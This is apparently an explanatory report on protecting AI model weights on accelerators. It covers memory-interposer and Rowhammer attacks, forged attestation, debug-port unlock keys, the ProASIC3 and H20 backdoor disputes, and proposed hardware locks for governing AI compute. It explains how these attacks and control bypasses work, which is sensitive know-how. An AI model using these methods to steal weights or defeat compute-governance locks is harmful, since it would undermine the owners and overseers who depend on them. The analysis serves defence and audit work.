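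*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), disclosed in September, brought active attacks to DDR5. DDR5's new command format blocks the address trick, so the attack makes the memory module silently discard selected writes. The parts cost $159 per system, and the interposer runs at the memory's full speed, whereas TEE.fail had to slow the memory down.

On Intel's TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues used an interposer to drop writes and take over the tables that map a virtual machine's addresses to physical memory. They then tried to switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, which Intel had locked. Each attempt had a 50 percent chance of success, so at least one of four attempts would succeed about 94 percent of the time. Once debug mode was on, the host could copy the victim's memory in readable form and restore the original settings.

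That result holds only under TDX's default integrity setting. Forging a launch measurement, which makes a malicious virtual machine look like a trusted one, also worked under the stronger setting. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD's SEV-SNP is more limited.

### Why old ciphertext still decrypts

Encryption hides a value but doesn't show when the processor wrote it. Suppose the processor stores the encrypted setting "allow" at 9:00 and replaces it with "deny" at 9:05. If an attacker restores the 9:00 ciphertext or blocks the 9:05 write, the processor will still read "allow". The old data decrypts correctly because the key and the address haven't changed. An ordinary integrity check won't detect this if the attacker also restores the old check value, because that value was valid at 9:00.

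To detect the replay, the processor needs freshness, a guarantee that memory holds the latest value. In one method, each block of memory has a counter that increases with every write, and the processor uses that counter in the encryption. The processor must also prevent attackers from rolling back the counters.

Intel's earlier SGX technology for personal computers resisted replay attacks, but supported at most 512 MB of encrypted memory. Intel dropped replay protection on servers so that it could encrypt up to 1 TB. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that Intel has also discontinued the PC version, partly because it reduced performance. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the server encryption through a microcode update, so a fix will require new processors.

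Counters would also take up 8.75 GB of an H100's 80 GB of memory if every 64 bytes had a 7-byte counter. But weights rarely change while a model is answering requests, so a GPU could probably use one counter for a much larger block of them and save most of that space.

### What a broken host means for the GPU

Nvidia's confidential mode works only with a protected virtual machine on the server's processor, so an attacker who can fake the virtual machine doesn't have to attack the GPU. Chuang and colleagues did this by signing reports for unprotected software with a stolen Intel key and presenting a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. Applications that relied on these checks accepted the machine.

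The GPU's report was genuine, and its debug port might well have been closed. A customer who trusted the combined evidence would still have sent the key for the weights to an unprotected program. The combined check that Kostal and colleagues propose might not have caught this either, because it depends on a genuine report from the processor.

Copying a model from storage is also much faster than reading it through JTAG. An operator who obtained the decryption key could copy a 640 GB model over a 10-gigabit network link in under nine minutes, while reading it from eight accelerators through one JTAG chain would take at least 28 hours.

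Nobody has clearly taken responsibility for protecting the whole server from devices that record memory traffic. Nvidia aims to stop such attacks, but Intel and AMD exclude them from what their processors protect against. According to *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations. A customer therefore can't assume that Nvidia's stated scope covers the whole server.

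Some attacks on the host need no interposer. Researchers at ETH Zurich used malicious motherboard firmware to misroute memory traffic while an AMD server started (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). The attack gave the host full access to protected virtual machines and let it forge attestation reports, with a 100 percent success rate. AMD has released firmware updates. XCA's *Mior* (September 2026) describes another software-only attack on the same AMD protection, with similar results. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes using flaws in the fuse controller of an older AMD server processor to steal the secret from which the chip derives its attestation key.

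Customers can reduce the risk by accepting only processors in known locations. After the TEE.fail disclosure, some blockchain projects began checking the location of their hardware or listing approved processors. Such a list would stop an anonymous operator, but the customer would again depend on the staff and locks at those locations.

### Why HBM is harder to tap

A DDR5 module sits in a socket, so a technician can add a DDRop board within minutes. HBM has no socket. The factory attaches the stacks beside the accelerator die, on a thin silicon base inside the package. (The industry also calls this base an interposer, but it is part of the normal package and has nothing to do with the attack device.)

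An HBM3 stack has 1,024 data lines, with contacts spaced tens of micrometers apart on its underside. The kind of DDR5 channel that Chuang and colleagues tapped has 32 data lines plus a few for error correction. To tap HBM, an attacker would have to open the package, reach the buried wires without breaking them and capture their signals while the chip kept running. Nobody has published a successful attempt.

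This difficulty is why Nvidia leaves the H100's memory unencrypted. Gu and colleagues explain that the GPU can instead set aside most of it, for example 90 percent, as a protected region that the host can't read or write directly. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), which covers the newer generation, describes the weights as protected in GPU memory but mentions encryption only for the links between chips. Neither account gives a buyer reason to assume that HBM is encrypted.

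Even if Nvidia encrypted the HBM, an open debug port could still expose the weights. A debug bridge that reads memory through the accelerator's own memory controller would receive decrypted data. Encryption would help against the separate test port on the memory stack, because that port bypasses the main die.

Cooling is another possible route. Memory keeps its contents longer when cold, and *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* raises the possibility that an attacker could chill a GPU's memory, reset the GPU and read what remains. On an H100, the firmware erases the memory before anyone can use it again, so the attacker would also have to prevent that.

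### Flipping bits from software

An attacker needs only permission to run a program on the GPU to attempt a Rowhammer attack, which flips bits by repeatedly accessing neighboring rows of memory. *GPUHammer* (2025) reported the first such flips on an Nvidia GPU, the RTX A6000, a workstation card whose GDDR6 memory sits in separate chips around the GPU. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers produced only eight flips, but a single one cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80 percent to 0.1 percent.

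The researchers did this by flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight stored as a 16-bit floating-point number. Changing that bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 65,536, so 0.5 becomes 32,768, which is far larger than the numbers it is added to. The attacker must first get the victim's weights placed on a vulnerable memory cell, which the researchers did on a GPU that two users took turns using.

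Larger models can be fragile too. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which flipping 13 of 93 million bits reduced another image model's accuracy from 69.8 to 0.1 percent. Fewer than ten flips can ruin a language model with about a billion parameters. The attackers in these studies searched for the most damaging bits, so random flips would usually do far less harm.

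In 2026, attackers moved from spoiling models to taking over machines. By flipping bits in the GPU's page tables, which decide what memory each program may use, they could read and write data belonging to others. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) reports that two of the attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, gave full control of the host's memory. Both worked only when the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which host memory a device can reach, was off, as it is by default in the BIOS. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes a similar takeover that is possible even on a machine with one customer.

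Nvidia advised turning on error correction (ECC), which repairs any single flipped bit in a 16-byte block. ECC detects two flips but can't repair them, and three can look like a repairable error. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) hammered the target rows much harder than earlier attacks had. On the A6000, GPUHammer had caused 16 flips per gigabyte and GDDRHammer 758, but GPUThor caused about 114,000 with ECC off.

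With error correction on, Lin and colleagues recorded 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption in four banks of the A6000's memory. The GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds after an uncorrectable error, long enough to use the corrupted data. The researchers spent four days finding suitable bits without triggering errors, then gained control of memory in less than two minutes. Nvidia issued a security notice on August 21, 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*.

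A tenant could also use these errors to make a healthy GPU look defective. Lin and colleagues caused enough of them within 18 hours to make the A6000 eligible for return under Nvidia's warranty rules. An operator that trusts the error counters might then send a working card out of a guarded building with any secrets still in its flash.

None of this has worked on an accelerator with HBM. Lin and colleagues saw no flips on the one such GPU they tested, an Nvidia A30 with HBM2, or on several newer GPUs with other memory. They tried only 1 GB of each card's memory, and none of the cards had HBM3. Other researchers have flipped bits directly in HBM chips, so the A30 may have a defense that the pattern Lin's team used didn't defeat. Newer HBM also has error correction inside the memory chips, which hides single flips but not necessarily several at once.

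### How much a locked port is worth

| Route | Equipment | Other requirements | Effect | Works on HBM? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open debug port | JTAG adapter | Physical access or control of the BMC | Reads and alters | Yes, if the debug bridge reaches it |
| Laser on a locked port | About $250,000 | The chip and specialist skill | Reopens debug access | Shown only on a microcontroller |
| WireTap | Up to $1,000 | One visit and host control | Reads | No, server DDR4 only |
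| Battering RAM | Under 50 euros | One visit and host control | Reads and alters | No, server DDR4 only |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | One visit and host control | Reads keys | No, server DDR5 only |
| DDRop | $159 | One visit and host control | Reads and alters | No, server DDR5 only |
| Fabricked or Mior | None | Host control | Reads and alters | No, server memory only |
| GPUThor | None | Permission to run a GPU program | Alters, then reads | No flips on the one HBM card tested |
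| Probing the package | Laboratory tools, cost unknown | A chip that survives opening | Would read | No published attempt |

People who consider the debug port the greatest danger can point to the table's last column. Every cheap physical attack listed reaches only the server's memory, while debug access works from inside the chip and bypasses any encryption. Debug access is also more precise. A Rowhammer attacker can change only cells that happen to be weak, while someone with full debug access could change 13 chosen bits in well under a millisecond.

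The opposing view is that locking the port only makes attackers use another route, and the prices support this. An operator who finds the port locked can attack the server for $159, and one with a suitable software flaw pays nothing for equipment. A thief needs only one readable copy of the weights, which have to pass through the server to reach HBM.

Each argument is right about a different attacker. An operator who rents out servers already controls the host software, so locking the port adds little unless the customer has some other way to trust the host. A maintenance technician with a key to the rack but no administrator password could not use any of the four interposer attacks, but an open debug port might work. Recording the PCIe link would also work if confidential mode was off and the recorder was in place when the model loaded.

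A thief who takes a module home needs the debug port to get the stored keys and firmware, because there is no server to attack. A tenant without physical access can't connect a JTAG cable and would instead try bit flips or a software flaw that reaches the debug logic.

The lock is therefore most useful against technicians and thieves, and least useful against a dishonest operator. It doesn't replace a check on the weights. Rahaman and colleagues propose circuits that monitor a running model for unusual activity, which could reveal tampering by any route. Their detector caught between 74 and 95 percent of attacks on language models. It could only partly repair the damage, and it slowed the model by about 10 percent.

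### Testing every route on one accelerator

The evidence for these routes comes from different machines, so it can't show how much harder locking the port makes an attack. To measure that, someone would have to try every route on the same accelerator model and publish the results. The laboratory that tests the lock could do this in ordinary servers with the same test pattern in HBM, some with the debug port open, some with it locked, and some with it locked and confidential mode on.

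Separate teams would play the technician, the operator and the tenant, each with the same budget and perhaps 60 days. Different teams would attack the open and locked machines, because a team that had learned the chip's layout through an open port would have an advantage on a locked one. The laboratory would record how long each team took to read 1 MB of the pattern and to change one chosen value, how much it spent, and whether its attack showed up in the attestation reports. The tenant teams would hammer whole banks of HBM for at least 24 hours each, with error correction on and off, as Lin and colleagues did on GDDR6.

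The lock's value against each kind of attacker is the extra time and money that the easiest successful attack takes once the port is locked. If the operator's team needed one day with an open port and three with a locked one, the lock added two days. If the technician's team succeeded within an hour through an open port but failed for 60 days with the port locked, the lock would be among the most useful protections the maker could offer.

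## Who should hold the key that reopens the port?

Laboratory tests can show how well a lock resists attackers, but not whether the key holder will use the key honestly. OCP's rule for accelerator modules allows a cryptographic token to reopen debug access but doesn't specify who issues it. On a chip with Caliptra's signed unlock, the factory chooses the issuer when it programs the debug-key hashes.

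### Maker, operator, owner or several together

| Key holder | Whose data the holder could reach | What a stolen key could open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Any customer's | Every chip programmed for that key, perhaps a whole product line |
| Cloud operator | Its tenants' | The operator's fleet |
| Owner of the chips | Its own, and its tenants' if it rents them out | That owner's chips, including any it has sold |
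| Maker and owner jointly | Nobody's, unless both agree | Nothing without the other key |

The chip maker has the strongest practical claim to the key, because its failure analysts need test access to returned chips. But its key would do the most damage in the wrong hands, and its home government could order the company to unlock a foreign customer's accelerator. A thief with the maker's key would still need access to each chip, since Caliptra requires a signal at start-up and fresh signatures to unlock the port.

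A cloud operator with a key could diagnose a faulty machine on the spot. But the operator already has physical access and controls the host software, so the key would remove one of the few barriers that keep it from accessing its tenants' model weights.

If the owner holds the key, neither the maker nor the staff of a rented building can reopen the port. This works badly when the accelerators are sold, because the seller's key hash stays in the fuses and the seller can still reopen the chips' ports. If the owner loses the key, the accelerators keep working but nobody can debug them.

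Caliptra's hybrid signatures allow a simple form of joint control, since different organizations can hold the two private keys. The maker could keep the ECC key and the owner the post-quantum one, so that neither could open the port alone. The maker would have to know the buyer before programming the fuses. Splitting the keys also gives up the hedge that two signatures were meant to provide, because an owner who could break ECC with a quantum computer could open the port alone.

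The maker could require both parties' keys only for the debug level that reaches HBM, so routine diagnosis wouldn't have to wait for two signers.

### Shared secrets and per-chip secrets

Caliptra and OpenTitan each use one secret token across all their devices for one step, moving a chip out of the blank RAW state. Anyone who reverse-engineers one Caliptra chip might recover that token from its circuitry.

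A leak of that token would do little harm to customers, because a blank chip holds no keys or weights and a chip that has left RAW can't return to it. A thief who also had a supply of blank chips could test and program them without the maker's permission.

A shared token would be far more dangerous on chips in service than on chips in transit. OpenTitan therefore requires a different return-mode token for each device, but lets the maker decide whether the tokens that protect chips in transit are unique. Caliptra's provisioning guide reserves 16 bytes of fuses for a return-mode token but does not specify whether each chip needs its own. If a maker programmed the same value into every chip, one leak would let an attacker open any returned or stolen chip that can enter return mode.

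Giving each chip a separate token limits the damage from a leak only if nobody steals the whole list. A million 16-byte tokens take up 16 MB, small enough to copy to a USB stick. Signatures remove the need for a list, but the private signing key can authorize an unlock on every chip that accepts its signatures, so protection against an insider at the maker depends on how the maker stores and uses its keys.

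### What OpenTitan asks of the owner

OpenTitan distinguishes the silicon creator, who makes the chip, from the silicon owner, who runs software on it. The creator controls the token that moves a chip into return mode. OpenTitan's life-cycle document describes no step in which the owner approves this move. It mentions owner consent only for SCRAP, the permanent state for retired chips, and says none is required there.

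OpenTitan protects the owner's data by wiping flash and changing keys rather than by requiring permission, so a dishonest maker with the chip in hand could destroy the data but should not be able to read it.

An accelerator maker could add consent by requiring the owner's signature as well as the token. However, a badly damaged chip might be unable to check the signature, and such chips are often the ones that most need analysis. The maker could instead let the owner approve return mode before shipping the module, while the chip still works. Erasure would have to remain as a backup, because a thief who has the module could claim to be its owner.

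### Keeping insiders from misusing the key

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that creates private keys and signs with them without releasing them. An insider may be able to misuse an HSM while they have access to it, but can't keep a copy of the key. CHIPS Alliance recommends an HSM on an isolated factory network for signing Caliptra's identity certificates, though its provisioning guide doesn't give the same advice for debug keys.

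An HSM can also limit how often it signs. At the rates Google reports for its own chips, a maker with a million accelerators in service would receive fewer than 500 for detailed analysis over their lifetime, or about two a week over five years. If the HSM allowed five unlocks a day, legitimate work would rarely reach the limit, and an insider with a month of unsupervised access could unlock at most about 150 chips.

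Requiring several people to approve each signature makes it harder for one employee to act alone. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) recommends such a quorum, along with hardware security modules and different keys for different batches of chips. Its keys license an accelerator to run, but the same precautions suit debug keys. With a three-of-five rule, an attacker has to bribe or deceive three people, and the maker can still sign when two are away.

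The chip checks only the finished signatures, which don't show whether three people approved them or one. Customers have to trust the maker's claim about the quorum or have an auditor check it. Splitting the two Caliptra keys between maker and owner is stronger in this respect because the chip itself enforces the split.

A log of unlocks should record the chip's identifier, the debug level, the reason and the names of the approvers. The log is more useful if the owner can read it, since the owner knows which accelerators it sent for repair and can spot an unlock on one that never left the rack. Unlocks made with a key copied out of the HSM would not appear in the log, so the chip should also keep its own count of unlocks in memory that nobody can reset.

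Microsemi made the chip in the best-known dispute over a factory test key. It later sold a system that uses hardware security modules to manage keys and keeps an audit trail, according to Design & Reuse. That system is for programming customers' chips, not reopening debug ports.

### The ProASIC3 case

*Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (Skorobogatov and Woods, 2012) examines the ProASIC3, a programmable chip that Actel had designed and Microsemi had since taken over. Military and industrial customers used it partly because Actel said nobody could read the chip's configuration through JTAG or any other method.

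The researchers studied the maker's programming files to learn the ordinary JTAG commands, then searched for others. They found one that required a 128-bit key. They recovered the key in about a day by measuring tiny changes in the chip's power use as it checked their guesses. They estimated that a conventional power-analysis setup would have taken about 2,000 years.

The key unlocked many undocumented functions, including reading the configuration, which the chip supposedly could not do. The researchers also used hidden test registers to recover a design from an erased chip. They reported the same access in related products and warned that nobody could patch chips already in the field, and that a worm carrying the key could attack them remotely. The second warning implies that many chips shared one key, although the researchers don't say so directly.

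Skorobogatov and Woods called the feature a deliberate backdoor. They accepted that makers hide test commands in chips, but objected to commands that give access to a customer's protected design. Microsemi replied that it was an internal facility for factory testing and failure analysis (eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries*). It also said that nobody could enter the facility on a programmed device without the customer's passcode (SecurityWeek's *Chinese Chip Maker Comments on Backdoor Found on Chip*; Microsemi is American, despite the headline).

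According to Evertiq, the researchers answered that the passcode protected the feature only if the customer had also programmed a special fuse, which the maker didn't tell customers about. In *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, Skorobogatov later reported that Microsemi had confirmed the feature was the factory test interface. He also rejected press reports that China had planted it, which the paper had never claimed.

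The same circuit can be both a "test facility" and a "backdoor". The first term describes why the maker built it, and the second describes what it let an outsider do to a customer who didn't know about it. The distinction matters for blame and for whether a buyer can trust the company's next product, but much less for the customer's data, which was exposed either way. It is more useful to ask whether the key worked without the customer's passcode, because a laboratory can answer that by testing chips with the special fuse set and unset.

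If the researchers were right about the fuse, Microsemi had already built joint control into the chip, but customers didn't get it because nobody told them to enable it.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

In July 2025, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors in the H20, a less powerful accelerator it designed for the Chinese market under US export limits. Nvidia answered in August that its chips have no backdoors and should have none. No published examination of the H20 has settled whether it contains one.

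The regulator had some reason to ask. Members of the US Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make exporters verify where advanced chips are, and a foreign buyer can't easily inspect firmware that only Nvidia can sign. But the bill is not evidence that a chip has a hidden function, and China also has an industrial interest in steering buyers towards domestic accelerators. Nvidia has a commercial interest in denying the charge, though it would also lose customers everywhere if someone found a backdoor.

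A denial of backdoors does not settle whether Nvidia's own analysts can reopen the debug port on a returned GPU. Such access could be legitimate, documented and physically limited, but a Chinese buyer would still want to know who holds the key and whether the US government could demand its use.

By late 2026, the argument had shifted to a newer chip and to location tracking. President Trump had allowed sales of the more powerful H200 to China in December 2025, but The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that Beijing was slow to approve purchases. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that Nvidia has since told investors it has stopped selling H200s there. Neither fact shows what Chinese officials concluded about the H20.

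On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require non-US neoclouds, companies that mainly rent out AI computing, to run its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool lets Nvidia verify the identity and location of GPUs during US export inspections (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). Nvidia announced the tool and the provider installs it, so it isn't a backdoor like the ProASIC3's, but it does give an American company, and through it the US government, information about machines in other countries.

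The Chip Security Act is close to passing. According to Eastland, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed in early December to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress still has to pass. Rehman quotes a March version of the act in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or periodic inspections, so the law could work without any change to the chip.

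Nvidia representatives told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that the company could implement the chip-tracking measures, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and the semiconductor industry's trade group has called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Even if Foster is right that Nvidia could add tracking, today's chips may not contain it.

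### Locks that must hold against the owner

So far, the lock has protected the owner, but proposals to have the chip itself enforce limits on AI use treat the owner as a possible attacker. An owner who could open the debug port might copy the key that proves the chip's identity and use it on another machine, making a smuggled accelerator appear to be in an approved country.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers location checks, verified reports on training runs and licenses that a chip needs to keep working. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues expect attackers to range from companies that fear discovery to states that don't care who notices. They don't assume today's chips would withstand such attackers, because most research on tamper resistance concerns smart cards and microcontrollers. They want researchers to test existing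 protections on AI hardware, and suggest sealed enclosures that wipe keys or disable the chip when someone breaks in. Such an enclosure could also keep out technicians and failure analysts.

Petrie's design is meant to stop a secret, non-state project with a budget of $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips, and he considers defending against governments a more ambitious goal. That budget would buy 4,000 laser setups like the one Plin used on the RP2350. Petrie proposes putting thousands of small security blocks in each accelerator. Each block disables a piece of essential circuitry unless the block has recently received a signed license. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5 percent of an H100's transistors.

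This design assumes that an attacker can defeat some blocks but not most of them without ruining the chip. Test access could undermine that assumption. Each block counts down its remaining allowance, and if the counters sat in ordinary scan chains, someone with scan access might refill them all at once. To prevent this, the designer would have to keep the blocks out of the scan chains and test them some other way. Petrie's list of hardware attacks covers lasers, probes and malicious circuits, but not the chip's own test circuits.

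Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, doubts that the small blocks leave enough room for protection against power analysis and glitches. Ansari separates attackers into commercial companies, well-funded non-state groups and states, and thinks hardware should make cheating more expensive than complying for the first two. Against states, Ansari thinks it is enough for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find, as in nuclear inspections. A state could open individual chips in a laboratory, but opening thousands would be impractical. Ansari considers a malicious change at the factory a more serious threat from a state because it would reach every chip.

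An owner-held debug key is incompatible with all of this, and a maker-held key requires every other country to trust the maker's government. Joint custody fits better, but Ansari rates multi-party control of training runs as speculative because no prototype exists and nobody has settled what happens if one party doesn't respond. An unresponsive party is a smaller problem for debug keys, because a missing signature only delays a repair, whereas on a training license it could stop a data center.

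Joint custody also needs parties with different interests. O'Gara and colleagues cite the Clipper chip of the 1990s, an American encryption chip with built-in government access that never came into wide use. The government planned to split each chip's key between two agencies, but both were part of the government that wanted access.

### What an audit could settle

Nobody can prove that a chip as complex as an accelerator has no hidden function, but an audit can determine who can open the port, what that gives them access to, and whether the owner would find out.

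The maker would first publish what each debug level opens, how many chips share each key, who holds the keys and how the chip records an unlock. This needn't reveal any secret, because a signature lock stays secure even when outsiders know its design.

Independent laboratories would then compare the disclosure with real chips, which buyers should pick from ordinary stock. They could try every JTAG instruction code, as Skorobogatov and Woods did with the ProASIC3. Even with a 32-bit instruction register, trying all 4.3 billion codes would take just over an hour at 50 MHz and 50 clock cycles per try. This search could miss a function that responds only to a secret key or sequence, so the laboratories would also need the design files.

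Petrie recommends taking apart and imaging a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorized changes. If someone had altered 1 percent of the chips, auditors would need to sample about 300 for a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered chip. If every chip had been altered, a single chip would be enough, provided the auditors recognized the change.

Auditors would also compare the HSM's count of signatures with the maker's log, and the log with the unlock counts on a sample of chips in service. A mismatch would suggest a missing record or a copied key. Auditors would have to repeat these checks, because a clean result covers only the firmware and keys in use that day.

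In the H20 dispute, one laboratory chosen by the Chinese buyers and another chosen by Nvidia could test the same chips and publish their results. Nvidia would have to disclose closely guarded design details to the buyers' laboratory, and US export rules might forbid that. A single laboratory in a third country, accepted by both sides, might be easier to arrange, though its findings would persuade only people who trusted it.
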